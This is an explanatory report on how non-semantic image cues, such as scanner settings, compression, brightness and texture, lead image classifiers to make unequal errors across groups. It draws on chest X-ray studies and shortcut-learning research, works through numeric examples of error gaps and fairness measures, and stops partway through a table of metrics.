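# Bias in Image Classifiers from Non-Semantic Cues: How It Arises and How It Is Measured

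## What are non-semantic cues and unequal error rates?

An image classifier is a computer program that sorts pictures into categories, such as "fluid around the lung" and "no fluid around the lung". Hospitals use classifiers to help read X-rays, and other organisations use them to analyse faces or flag AI-generated photographs. In this report, bias mainly means that a classifier makes more mistakes on one group of people than on another. Some of that bias comes from non-semantic cues, which are properties of an image that have little to do with its content, such as its brightness, the amount of compression, or the settings of the machine that took it. For example, a classifier may label two copies of a photograph differently because one is slightly darker, even though a person would see the same thing in both. If the darker pictures come mostly from one group, most of the resulting errors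 fall on that group.

### Two patients with the same disease

Suppose two patients each have a pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid between the lung and the chest wall. One can walk to the radiology department and stand with their chest against the detector plate, so the X-ray beam enters through the back. This is the posteroanterior (PA) view. The other is in intensive care, where a technician brings a portable machine to the bed, places the plate behind the patient and takes the image from the front. This is the anteroposterior (AP) view. The fluid is visible in both images.

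*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial tools on 1,707 chest X-rays from a hospital in Ankara, using CT scans to confirm the diagnoses. One tool, labelled vendor B, found 72.3% of the visible effusions on PA X-rays and 44.7% on portable AP ones, so it missed about one in four effusions in patients who could walk and more than half in patients who were in bed. The other tool found 85.6% and 82.6% on the same X-rays, so the portable ones still contained enough information to find most effusions.

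The view may not be the only cause. Yayan (2026), in *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, analysed 112,104 X-rays from a public American dataset and describes two differences that occur together. In the AP view, the heart is farther from the plate and looks bigger, and if the patient is lying down, fluid can spread along the back as a diffuse haze instead of pooling with a curved upper edge. The patients also differ, because doctors mostly use the AP view for people too ill to stand. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds that an X-ray was labelled "effusion" were 1.66 times as high for AP pictures as for PA pictures. Separating the two effects would require AP and PA pictures of the same people, which the dataset does not include.

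### From a score to an error gap

Developers build a classifier by showing it many images with known labels and adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches the labels well. Many different rules can fit the same training images (Bell and Wang, 2024, *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*), and developers have only limited control over which one the training finds. The finished classifier gives each new image a score for how strongly it resembles the positive examples. It answers "yes" if the score is above a threshold and "no" if it is below. Lowering the threshold of a classifier that detects disease catches more cases but also causes more false alarms.

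Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 100 people in each group have the disease. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, classifier says yes | 80 | 65 |
| Ill, classifier says no | 20 | 35 |
| Healthy, classifier says yes | 90 | 45 |
| Healthy, classifier says no | 810 | 855 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 5% |

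A group is a set of people who share an attribute such as race, sex, age or skin tone, and for whom an auditor counts the classifier's errors separately. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the classifier calls negative, here 20 of 100 in one group and 35 of 100 in the other. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that it calls positive. Medical papers usually report sensitivity, which is 100% minus the FNR, and specificity, which is 100% minus the FPR. An error gap is the difference in FNR or FPR between groups at a stated threshold.

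In the table, the FNR is 15 percentage points higher for group B, while the FPR is 5 points higher for group A. Which gap matters more depends on the consequences of the decision. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* focuses on people whom a classifier wrongly labels healthy, since they don't get the treatment they need. Overall accuracy would mislead an auditor here. It is 89% for group A and 92% for group B, because healthy people outnumber the ill nine to one, so group B's lower FPR outweighs its higher FNR.

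Researchers also use AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. If three ill people score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2, the ill person scores higher in five of the six possible ill-healthy pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If darker pictures lowered all five scores by 0.2, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but at a threshold of 0.45 the classifier would miss two of the three ill people instead of one.

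*CLARiTy (2025)* describes a chest X-ray classifier tested on 25,595 images. One version had similar average AUROCs for men (0.809) and women (0.806). The gaps were larger between PA (0.803) and AP (0.786) images, and between patients under 40 (0.749) and those aged 40 to 59 (0.805). The AUROC for all images, 0.808, is slightly higher than for either view alone, probably because AP images generally get higher scores. This improves the overall ranking, since AP patients are ill more often, but it doesn't help rank AP patients against each other.

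The threshold may also explain part of the contrast between the two tools in Ankara. Vendor A's tool flags effusions more readily. Counted by patient, it caught 91.3% of effusions and correctly cleared 87.1% of people without one, while vendor B's caught 60.5% and cleared 95.5%. If portable images lower scores somewhat, a tool with a lower threshold can still flag effusions despite the drop. Comparing the two tools' scores would settle this, but Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues did not have scores for both.

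"Bias" can mean uneven performance across groups or predictions that depend on an attribute. *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* (Li, Khayatkhoei et al., 2025) examined 415 papers and found that many confuse the two. A face recogniser that errs more often on women has the first kind of bias. A bank's system that approves men more often than women has the second, which can be measured without knowing who would have repaid. Neither kind implies the other. For example, a perfect disease classifier has no error gap, but it gives more positive results in a group where the disease is more common. Reliance on a non-semantic cue is the second kind of bias, where the attribute is a property of the picture. It becomes a fairness problem when it produces uneven errors between groups of people.

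### Kinds of non-semantic cue

A non-semantic cue is an image property that can change without changing what the picture shows. Some of these properties come from how the image was captured, including the camera or scanner, exposure, lighting and angle of view. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models (2026)* reports that a radiology resident, asked what makes a collection of X-rays diverse, named the scanner first, because manufacturers' reconstruction software gives the images different textures. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI (2025)* reports that a detector's sensitivity fell by 6.35% on one of the two standard mammogram views, although a second dataset showed no significant difference.

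Other cues come from processing after capture. JPEG compression discards fine detail, resizing blends neighbouring pixels, and sharpening exaggerates edges. Medical scans are also displayed with a contrast window, which sets the range of measured values shown as shades from black to white. The same scan looks quite different under two different windows.

These traces are often invisible to people but fairly easy for software to detect. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) studied 47 encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recover an image's processing history from those numbers alone. With encoders that had learned by matching pictures to text, the classifier could pick the correct level of JPEG compression out of six more than 80% of the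 time. Camera settings were harder to identify. The researchers masked 95% of each picture to stop the classifier from guessing the camera from the subject. Even so, with every picture-and-text encoder, the classifier picked the correct manufacturer out of nine more than 20% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

Ramos and colleagues also tested whether the traces affect recognition. A program labelled each test image by finding the most similar training images. When only training images from the correct category had the same compression level as the test image, the match helped the program choose the right label. When only images from the other categories had that level, the match pulled it towards wrong answers. The researchers say these are artificial extremes. When compression levels were scattered at random, accuracy was typically only slightly below the baseline, so the damage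 depends on how closely the cue correlates with the categories.

The remaining kind is surface statistics, namely texture, average colour and spatial frequency. Spatial frequency describes how quickly brightness changes across an image. Low frequencies carry broad shading and large shapes, and high frequencies carry edges, grain and fine texture. Surface statistics overlap with the other kinds, since a new scanner changes the texture and compression removes high frequencies. They can also reveal information about people. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite work that predicted a patient's race from only an X-ray's grey-level counts, but warn that a model able to detect race does not necessarily use it.

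### Where the boundary runs

Researchers disagree about which properties count as irrelevant. In *An Experimental Study of Semantic Continuity for Deep Learning Models*, for example, Wu, Sang and colleagues (2020) class changes in brightness, contrast, saturation and hue as "non-semantic perturbations". This suits photographs of everyday objects but not some other tasks. Hue is irrelevant to reading a handwritten digit, but dermatologists use colour to judge whether a mole is dangerous. Traces of compression and processing may be relevant evidence when the task is to detect AI-generated images, and Ramos and colleagues suspect that general-purpose encoders detect fakes through the same sensitivity that lets them infer camera settings. These traces can also mislead a detector. If the real photographs in a training set are all JPEG files and the generated ones are not, it may learn to recognise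 JPEG compression instead of signs that an image was generated.

Researchers disagree most about background. A classifier that has seen cows in pastures and camels in deserts may call a cow on sand a camel, and most researchers treat the sand as irrelevant. But Bell and Wang point to a photograph in ImageNet, a standard training dataset, that shows a person posing proudly with a catch and has the single label "tench", a kind of fish. Only the fish is relevant if the task is just to predict the label, but someone who wanted to know what is going on in the picture would need the rest of it too.

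In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal, but machine learning researchers seldom use this definition. Bell and Wang coded 287 papers and found it in 12. The most common objection to a correlation was that it fails to hold on new data (126 papers), followed by objections that it is irrelevant to the task (104), that it does harm (80), and that a human would not use it (53); some papers gave several. All four objections apply to a well-known pneumonia classifier that relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, in slightly different positions at different hospitals. However, a correlation can be non-causal and still hold on new data. Peak moonlight predicts the tides without causing them, because the moon's phase drives both, and a model that used it would do reasonably well anywhere.

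Formal definitions still require judgment. *The Clever Hans Mirage (2024)* defines a spurious attribute as one that is attached to an image and is non-predictive of its class, which assumes that someone has already decided what the class means. Whether a cue is non-semantic depends on what the picture shows, but whether it is a shortcut also depends on the label. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, but not because of what the label means. For example, a compression trace is non-semantic in both a holiday photograph and a suspected fake, but it is a shortcut for sorting cats from dogs and possibly a legitimate clue for spotting the fake.

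### Three other sources of bias

Non-semantic cues are one of several possible causes of an error gap. A group with few training examples may also get worse results because training minimises the average error. If a group supplies 2% of the images, a rule that raises its error rate by 10 points raises the average by only 0.2 points, so training does little to prevent this. Li and colleagues name too few examples as the likely cause of uneven performance. That is often right, but it does not cover the case of the two effusion patients, where picture settings may matter whatever the group sizes.

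Labels can also reflect prejudice or uneven care. If doctors have tended to overlook a disease in one group, the classifier learns to overlook it too. Software can cause similar errors, and Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give the example of a program that extracts labels from radiology reports less reliably in some languages. They relabelled 25% of the ill people in one group as healthy, in eleven combinations of medical dataset and attribute. The effect depended on how well a model could predict the group from the image. When the AUROC for this prediction was below 0.9, diagnostic accuracy did not fall significantly, but when it was higher, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group. A model can learn a separate, worse rule for a group only if it can identify the group from the image, and presumably it could do so from a scanner's texture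 as well as from anatomy.

The last source is a real difference in what the images show. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, note that breast cancer looks different in men and women because breast density differs, and that age is a true risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. A classifier that ignored signs of age in a brain scan would do worse. A disease may also be harder to see in some groups than in others, so some gap may remain after good training. Their rough test for whether a link between group and disease is legitimate is to ask whether it would still exist if the classifier were used in an unbiased setting.

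One system can have all four problems. For example, a hospital network's rural clinics might serve mostly one ethnic group, use older scanners and contribute only 5% of the training images. Their overworked doctors might leave small effusions out of the reports that become labels, and their patients might arrive later, when other lung disease obscures the fluid. The FNR for that group will probably be higher, but the table of counts will not show which of the four problems contributed most. Jones and colleagues go further and construct pairs of cases, one fair and one unfair, that no analysis of the data alone could distinguish. The four problems still need different remedies. More images from the rural clinics would help with the shortage of examples, but their labels would come from the same incomplete reports.

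## How does reliance on a non-semantic cue lead to unequal errors?

An older scanner can cause extra errors only if it changes the classifier's scores. It can do this by destroying detail that the classifier needs, or by leaving traces in the image that the classifier learned to use because they helped it predict the training labels.

### Why training rewards any cue that predicts the label

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the classifier's scores match the labels. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) analyzed this process for a simple classifier in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. The label y is +1 for ill and −1 for healthy. A feature f is any number computed from a picture, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, and the simplest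 loss is the average of −y × score. Raising a feature's weight therefore lowers the loss by the size of the increase times the average of y × f, which measures how closely the feature correlates with the label. No other property of the feature affects the result, so if a sign of disease and a trace of the scanner predict the label equally well, an equal increase in the weight on either one lowers this loss by the same amount.

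Suppose half of the training patients are ill. The presence or absence of a smoothing filter in one scanner's software happens to match the label on 90% of images, while the presence or absence of a blunted lower corner of the lung, a typical sign of effusion, matches it on 80%. If the label y and each feature f are coded as +1 or −1, the average of y × f is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the filter and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for the blunted corner, so training at first raises the weight on the filter faster.

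Ilyas and colleagues also showed that ordinary photographs contain predictive features that people cannot see. They slightly altered each picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, so that an existing classifier put it in a randomly chosen category. They then relabelled the picture with that category, so most of the new labels would look wrong to a person. A classifier trained only on these pictures got 63.3% of ordinary test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the researchers chose the same wrong category for all pictures from a given original category, so that the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7%.

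Researchers call pictures with such small, deliberate alterations adversarial examples. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some of them exploit quirks of a particular network rather than patterns in the data, which limits what the 2019 theory explains about attacks on classifiers. The training result still holds, because a network trained on the altered pictures could not have reached 63% accuracy on ordinary photographs unless those pictures contained real predictive patterns.

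The 2019 experiments did not identify the invisible features. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examined one candidate, the traces of compression and camera settings that Ramos's earlier study had found in encoders. These settings vary with the subject of a photograph. In a large collection of captioned web images, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, and exposure times differ between pictures of birds and pictures of kitchens.

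To test whether such links cause the sensitivity, Stojnić and colleagues recompressed the ImageNet training set. They paired each category with one of 22 compression settings, then compressed a chosen share of the pictures with their category's setting and the rest with a random one. As that share rose, the compression setting became easier to read from the network's internal features. Accuracy fell on ordinary test pictures but rose on test pictures with the same pairing. Resizing and camera make also became easier to read, though the researchers had not paired them with anything, so the network seems to have become more sensitive to fine pixel traces in general. In a normally trained network, these traces are easiest to read in the middle layers and fade in deeper ones, but after training with a strong pairing they stayed readable through the last layer.

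Weak pairings between compression and category did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and the natural link between the two in ImageNet is weak, with a Cramér's V of 0.047 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Classifiers of everyday photographs therefore probably lose little accuracy from it. The link can be much stronger in a medical dataset pooled from a few hospitals, each with its own scanners and its own share of ill patients.

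### Why an easy cue can beat a better one

How much a network uses a cue depends on more than how well the cue predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished predictivity, which is how often a feature indicates the right label, from availability, which is how easily a network can extract it. They generated artificial data with a core feature that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right at most that often, and made the shortcut easier to extract by multiplying its size in the input. When both features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified shortcut. The statistically best classifier for the same data also makes some use of the shortcut, but with 64-fold amplification the networks relied on it more than that classifier did, even when the shortcut was right only 85% of the time.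 This excess grew with network depth and was small in purely linear models.

Hermann and colleagues repeated the test with pictures that contained a coloured circle and a coloured square, where the colour of each shape was a clue to the label. A standard ResNet-18 network favoured the circle when it covered more of the picture, even if the square was the better clue. This probably matters for non-semantic cues, because compression or a scanner's grain affects the whole picture, while a small effusion takes up one corner. The researchers varied the size of objects, not the strength of a texture, so this extension is an inference, although they also suggest that networks favour backgrounds because of their size.

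Predictivity and availability are not fully separate. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available as its correlation with the label increases. It also found that learning speed does not always reveal a shortcut. In a set of bird photographs with two shortcuts, the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly, and the study's measure of availability could not detect the slower one.

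*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains the preference for simple cues by treating training as compression. On this account, a network behaves as if it minimised the combined length of a description of its rule and the corrections for the rule's mistakes on the training data. A complicated rule makes this total shorter only if there are enough examples. Suppose a rule that uses the scanner's filter takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 10% of pictures, and a rule that uses signs of disease takes 5,000 bits and is wrong on 2%. The corrections take about 0.47 bits per picture for the filter rule and 0.14 for the disease rule. The disease rule therefore saves 0.33 bits per picture, which makes up for its extra 4,900 bits after about 15,000 pictures.

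In the same invented example, if the disease rule improves predictions only for a group that supplies 2% of the pictures, the break-even point rises to about 750,000. More data can therefore remove a shortcut for most people long before it does so for a minority. Marty and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which extra data lets a network learn complicated but unreliable cues that would not have been worth learning from a smaller dataset.

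### Texture, the best-studied easy cue

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared people with convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the standard image classifiers of the time. They generated 1,280 pictures with the shape of one object and the surface texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin, and showed them to both groups. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while those of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, matched the texture 77.9% of the time.

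The network's preference for texture came largely from its training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and trained the same network on the repainted pictures. The network then classified by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. Texture alone is nearly enough to classify the original ImageNet pictures. A network limited to patches of 9 × 9 pixels had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of them, while a network with the same limit did so for 10% of the repainted pictures.

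Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. In the mixed pictures, the texture filled the background as well as the object, and it included pieces of recognisable outline. People also answered by clicking on icons of each object's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. They smoothed away surface detail while keeping edges, cut the picture into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy local shape, or converted the picture to grey. The table shows how much of the original accuracy remained.

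| | Local shape removed | Texture removed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (newer CNN) | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (transformer) | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP ViT (transformer trained on pictures and text) | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

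Shuffling the pieces leaves the texture intact, so a network that relied mainly on texture would have kept most of its accuracy, but the ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of it. The modern training recipe nearly halved that loss without changing the architecture, and the model trained on pictures and text came closest to people. But the smoothing does not remove all texture, and shuffling adds artificial edges that may lower a network's accuracy for other reasons.

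The 2018 and 2025 results can both be right, because Geirhos and colleagues measured which cue a network follows when two cues conflict, while Burgert and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on each cue in ordinary pictures. The 2025 measure is closer to what happens to a group whose scanner smooths away fine detail. By that measure, the older networks would lose about a fifth of their accuracy and the newer ones 5 to 13%.

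Work from 2026 has not settled which newer networks favour texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard encoders still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that the cue-conflict test showed no clear preference for shape in OpenCLIP, a family of encoders trained on pictures and text, and attributes this to the test. Its own measure linked higher accuracy to sensitivity to both shape and texture. An auditor cannot tell from the architecture alone how much a classifier relies on texture, because the same architecture can behave very differently after different training.

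How much a network relies on a cue also depends on the task. Burgert and colleagues trained the same network on five medical datasets and found that it relied more on colour than networks trained on everyday photographs did. Removing colour cut accuracy substantially on most of the datasets, though not on chest X-rays, which have no colour. Colour is a legitimate sign in stained tissue or on skin, but it also varies with the staining and the camera, so a non-semantic change in colour can cause more errors in these tasks.

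Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, studied the effect of texture in unaltered photographs. They recorded which objects an ImageNet classifier named when shown pictures of pure texture, then compared these results with its output on real photographs to infer the texture in each one. Accuracy differed by up to 66% between photographs with a category's dominant texture and photographs with other textures. Among natural photographs chosen because classifiers confidently get them wrong, more than 90% had a texture that did not fit the true category. Both figures probably overstate the role of texture, because the method infers the texture from the classifier's own output. If a classifier mistakes a photograph for a honeycomb, the method will tend to find a honeycomb-like texture in it, whatever caused the mistake. Volunteers who chose among four textures by eye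 agreed with the method 61% of the time.

Texture, colour and fine detail can also reveal where a picture came from. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, mixed a million pictures from each of three large web collections and trained a network to identify which collection each picture came from. It was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. A network given only the average colour of each picture reached 48.5%, partly because one collection is darker than the others. Another, given only the high frequencies, reached 79.2%.

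Much of the difference between the collections is in their subjects. When Zeng and colleagues passed the pictures through software that should remove compression traces, accuracy fell only to 77.4%. But a classifier can use the source as a shortcut no matter how it recognises the source. If one hospital contributed mostly images of ill patients, recognising the hospital helps predict the label.

### How many weak cues add up

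Many weak features can together bias a classifier, even without a strong shortcut. In *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, Leino, Black and colleagues (2018) created artificial data with two equally common classes, one reliable feature for each class, and 1,000 noisy features that were all weakly associated with the same class. With limited data, the usual training method gave the noisy features too much weight, and the classifier overpredicted that class by 24 percentage points. The excess shrank with more training data.

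Real networks showed a milder version of this effect. One network predicted whether people had labelled a celebrity's face "attractive", and overpredicted the more common answer by 7.7 points. After Leino and colleagues kept only the most influential features, the excess fell to 0.2 points and accuracy rose slightly, from 79.6% to 79.9%, so the weak features had biased the predictions without making them more accurate. Slight differences in brightness, grain or compression could have the same effect. If one group's pictures had more of these differences, that group's errors would be skewed too, but Leino and colleagues compared classes, not groups of people.

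### Four ways a cue can open a gap

If a classifier's scores depend on a cue, we can calculate what kind of gap in error rates will follow. Suppose healthy people's scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and ill people's scores follow the same curve around a mean of 2. With the threshold at 1, 15.9% of healthy people score above it and 15.9% of ill people score below it. Without any cue, groups A and B both have these error rates. The table shows four ways a cue can change them. In the first three, A's error rates stay the same.

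| Effect of the cue | Group | FPR | FNR | AUROC | Can a new threshold for B repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.921 | Not needed |
| Lowers B's scores | B | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.921 | Yes |
| Reveals the group | B | 4.5% | 37.9% | 0.921 | Yes, but total errors may rise |
| Hides signs of disease in B | B | 15.9% | 42.1% | 0.802 | No |
| Predicts the label in A only | A | 7.2% | 7.2% | 0.979 | |
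| | B | 24.6% | 24.6% | 0.848 | No |

### Shifted scores

Suppose B's pictures are darker and this lowers every score by 0.5, as portable X-rays may have done for one of the tools in Ankara. Healthy people in B now average −0.5 and ill people 1.5. Fewer healthy people score above the threshold, so the FPR falls to 6.7%, but 30.9% of ill people now score below it. B's AUROC is still 0.921, so it does not reveal the change in error rates. Lowering B's threshold from 1 to 0.5 restores both error rates to 15.9%.

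In practice, a cue rarely appears in all of one group's pictures and none of the other's. If 70% of B's pictures and 10% of A's are dark, the FNR is 26.4% for B and 17.4% for A. The gap is 9 points because darkness adds 15 points to the FNR and the share of dark pictures is 60 points higher in B (0.60 × 15 = 9). A cue with a large effect on scores therefore creates no gap if it is equally common in both groups, and even a cue with a modest effect can create one if it is concentrated in one group. Lowering the threshold for everyone in B would be a crude fix, because 30% of B's pictures have normal brightness. Lowering it for dark pictures in both groups would restore the original error rates exactly, but this requires measuring brightness.

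### A cue that reveals the group

Here, training makes the score depend on the cue because this reduces errors. Suppose half of the training patients in group A were ill but only 20% of those in group B, and that a scanner's texture reveals which group a picture comes from. A score of s is exp(2s − 2) times as likely to come from an ill person as from a healthy one. Multiplying this by the odds of illness in the group gives the odds that the patient is ill, and the most accurate rule classifies the patient as ill when those odds exceed 1. If a share p of the group is ill, the threshold for s is therefore 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p), which is 1 for A and 1.69 for B. A network with a single threshold of 1 gets the same result by subtracting 0.69 from the score of every picture with B's texture.

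With the threshold at 1.69, B's FPR is 4.5% and its FNR is 37.9%. Among 100 people from B, 80 healthy and 20 ill, the classifier misses 7.6 ill people and raises 3.6 false alarms, for 11.2 errors in total. With the threshold at 1, it would miss only 3.2 but raise 12.7 false alarms, for 15.9 errors. The loss counts a miss and a false alarm equally, so training favours the higher threshold, even though it misses more than a third of the ill people in B. At that threshold, the classifier also labels only 16% of B as ill, when 20% are. Leino and colleagues showed that even the best possible classifier can exaggerate in this way, and that removing the exaggeration always loses some accuracy.

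Moving B's threshold back to 1 would equalise the error rates but cause those extra false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm of a missed diagnosis and on whether 20% is the true rate of illness in B. The figure may only reflect how the data were collected, for instance if B's hospital contributed many routine check-ups. If half of the people in B who are later classified are ill, the learned rule makes 21.2 errors per 100 people and a threshold of 1 makes 15.9, so moving the threshold would also improve accuracy.

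### Lost signal

A cue can also remove information. Suppose B's scanner blurs the image so that the edge of the fluid looks more like healthy lung, and ill people in B score 1.2 on average instead of 2. Healthy people still average 0, so the FPR stays at 15.9%, but the FNR rises to 42.1% and the AUROC falls to 0.80.

No threshold can fix this. Lowering it to 0.2 brings the FNR back to 15.9% but raises the FPR to 42.1%. The best compromise is 0.6, where both error rates are 27.4%, and any other threshold makes one of them worse. Thresholds alone can equalise the groups only by raising A's errors to match, which researchers call levelling down. A better scanner would help, and so would a classifier that uses signs of disease that the blur doesn't remove, if there are any.

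When a group's images carry less information about the disease, the most accurate rule also depends more on how common the disease was among that group's training patients. If B's images are blurred and only 20% of B's training patients were ill, the best threshold for B rises to 1.76 and the FNR to 71%. Leino and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which 75% of examples belong to one class and the class averages are only half a standard deviation apart. The best classifier then assigns nearly everything to the larger class.

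### A correlation that holds for only one group

In the last case, a shortcut is useful but fails for one group. Suppose group A supplies 90% of the training pictures, and its hospitals usually send ill patients to a machine whose software smooths the image. In group A, 90% of the pictures of ill people are smoothed, compared with 10% of the pictures of healthy people. Group B's clinics smooth half of their pictures, whatever the diagnosis. Half of each group is ill, and nothing in a picture reveals which group it comes from.

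Across the whole training set, smoothing matches the label in 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86% of pictures. The most accurate rule therefore adds about 0.91 to the score of a smoothed picture and subtracts about 0.91 from the score of an unsmoothed one. The classifier errs on 2.8% of pictures where smoothing matches the diagnosis and 46.3% of pictures where it doesn't. Smoothing matches the diagnosis in 90% of A's pictures, so A's error rates are 0.9 × 2.8% + 0.1 × 46.3% = 7.2%. It matches in half of B's pictures, so B's error rates are 24.6%.

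Without the shortcut, the error rate would have been 15.9% for everyone. The shortcut lowers the average over all patients to 8.9%, so a developer who checks only overall accuracy will see a large improvement, even though B's error rate has risen by more than half.

B's FPR and FNR have both risen, so moving the threshold for B only lowers one by raising the other. A repair requires either treating smoothed and unsmoothed pictures from B differently, which means knowing both the patient's group and the machine's settings, or training the classifier to ignore smoothing. If B's clinics never smoothed their pictures, however, every score in B would be 0.91 too low. The FNR would be 46.3% and the FPR 2.8%, and a lower threshold for B would close the gap completely.

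### An experiment with an injected filter

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, deliberately created such a correlation. They used X-rays of 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure, each assessed for heart failure by at least two clinicians. They applied a Gaussian filter, which blends each pixel with its neighbours, to every image at one of two slightly different strengths. The strength matched the diagnosis perfectly in the training data but was unrelated to it in the test data. Every version of the training data contained the same patients, so a change in patients could not explain a drop in performance.

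A network trained without the link reached an AUROC of 0.82 for heart failure. The table shows the results with the link, and how well a separate network distinguished the two filter strengths.

| Filter strengths (standard deviation) | AUROC for telling the filters apart | AUROC for heart failure after training with the link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.53 |
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
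| 0.3 and 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

With the two pairs of filters that were easier to tell apart, the networks did hardly better than guessing on the test data, so they had learned almost nothing usable about heart failure. With the hardest pair, they kept more of their ability to diagnose it, which fits the idea that availability matters. The evidence for a drop with that pair is less clear. The drop from 0.82 to 0.62 was not significant in the researchers' test (p = 0.23), although the two 95% intervals do not overlap.

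Jabbour and colleagues also chose training patients so that their attributes matched the diagnosis. In one version, every training patient with heart failure was a woman and every one without it was a man. The AUROC on a test set without this link was 0.66, compared with 0.81 after training on data where sex and diagnosis were unrelated. In the same test with pneumonia, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.53 on one large public dataset and from 0.82 to 0.63 on another.

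The results for race are weaker. Skewed training made performance significantly worse, and one network trained that way reached an AUROC of 0.60, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.73. But only about 1% of the 679 training patients in the race version, perhaps seven people, had heart failure. The network also predicted race poorly from X-rays in this cohort, with an AUROC of 0.66 compared with 0.96 for sex. A skew towards patients with pacemakers did no measurable harm, though few patients had one. Training first on a related diagnosis without the skew recovered part of the lost performance for every attribute.

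A hospital is unlikely to produce anything close to a perfect match between attribute and diagnosis by accident, and the researchers reported AUROCs for the whole test set, not error rates for each group. One of their measurements still shows how unequal errors could arise. In the test patients, the heart-failure scores of a network trained on the sex-skewed data predicted heart failure with an AUROC of 0.59 and sex with an AUROC of 0.92. A classifier with such scores would raise more false alarms among women and miss more heart failure among men at almost any threshold.

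## How is an error gap measured, and what distorts the measurement?

Jabbour and colleagues trained a classifier whose heart-failure scores depended heavily on sex, but an AUROC for the whole test set doesn't show how many more women than men would get a false alarm. To measure this gap, an auditor has to choose a threshold, count the errors in each group and summarise the counts. Each step can change the size of the gap, and some can reverse it.

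### Measures that disagree

Suppose an auditor tests two classifiers on the same 2,000 people. Group A has 600 healthy people and 400 ill ones, and group B has 800 healthy and 200 ill. The table gives invented results.

| | Classifier 1, group A | Classifier 1, group B | Classifier 2, group A | Classifier 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 12 | 48 | 60 | 128 |
| Missed patients | 80 | 60 | 40 | 36 |
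| FPR | 2% | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| FNR | 20% | 30% | 10% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 90.8% | 89.2% | 90.0% | 83.6% |

The next table turns these counts into seven common measures. The last column is for a program that says "yes" to everyone.

| Measure | Formula | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR difference | FPR(B) − FPR(A) | 4 points | 6 points | 0 |
| FPR ratio | FPR(B) ÷ FPR(A) | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
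| FNR difference | FNR(B) − FNR(A) | 10 points | 8 points | 0 |
| FNR ratio | FNR(B) ÷ FNR(A) | 1.5 | 1.8 | undefined |
| Equalized-odds gap | larger of the FPR and FNR differences | 10 points | 8 points | 0 |
| Demographic-parity gap | difference in the share called positive | 14.4 points | 12.8 points | 0 |
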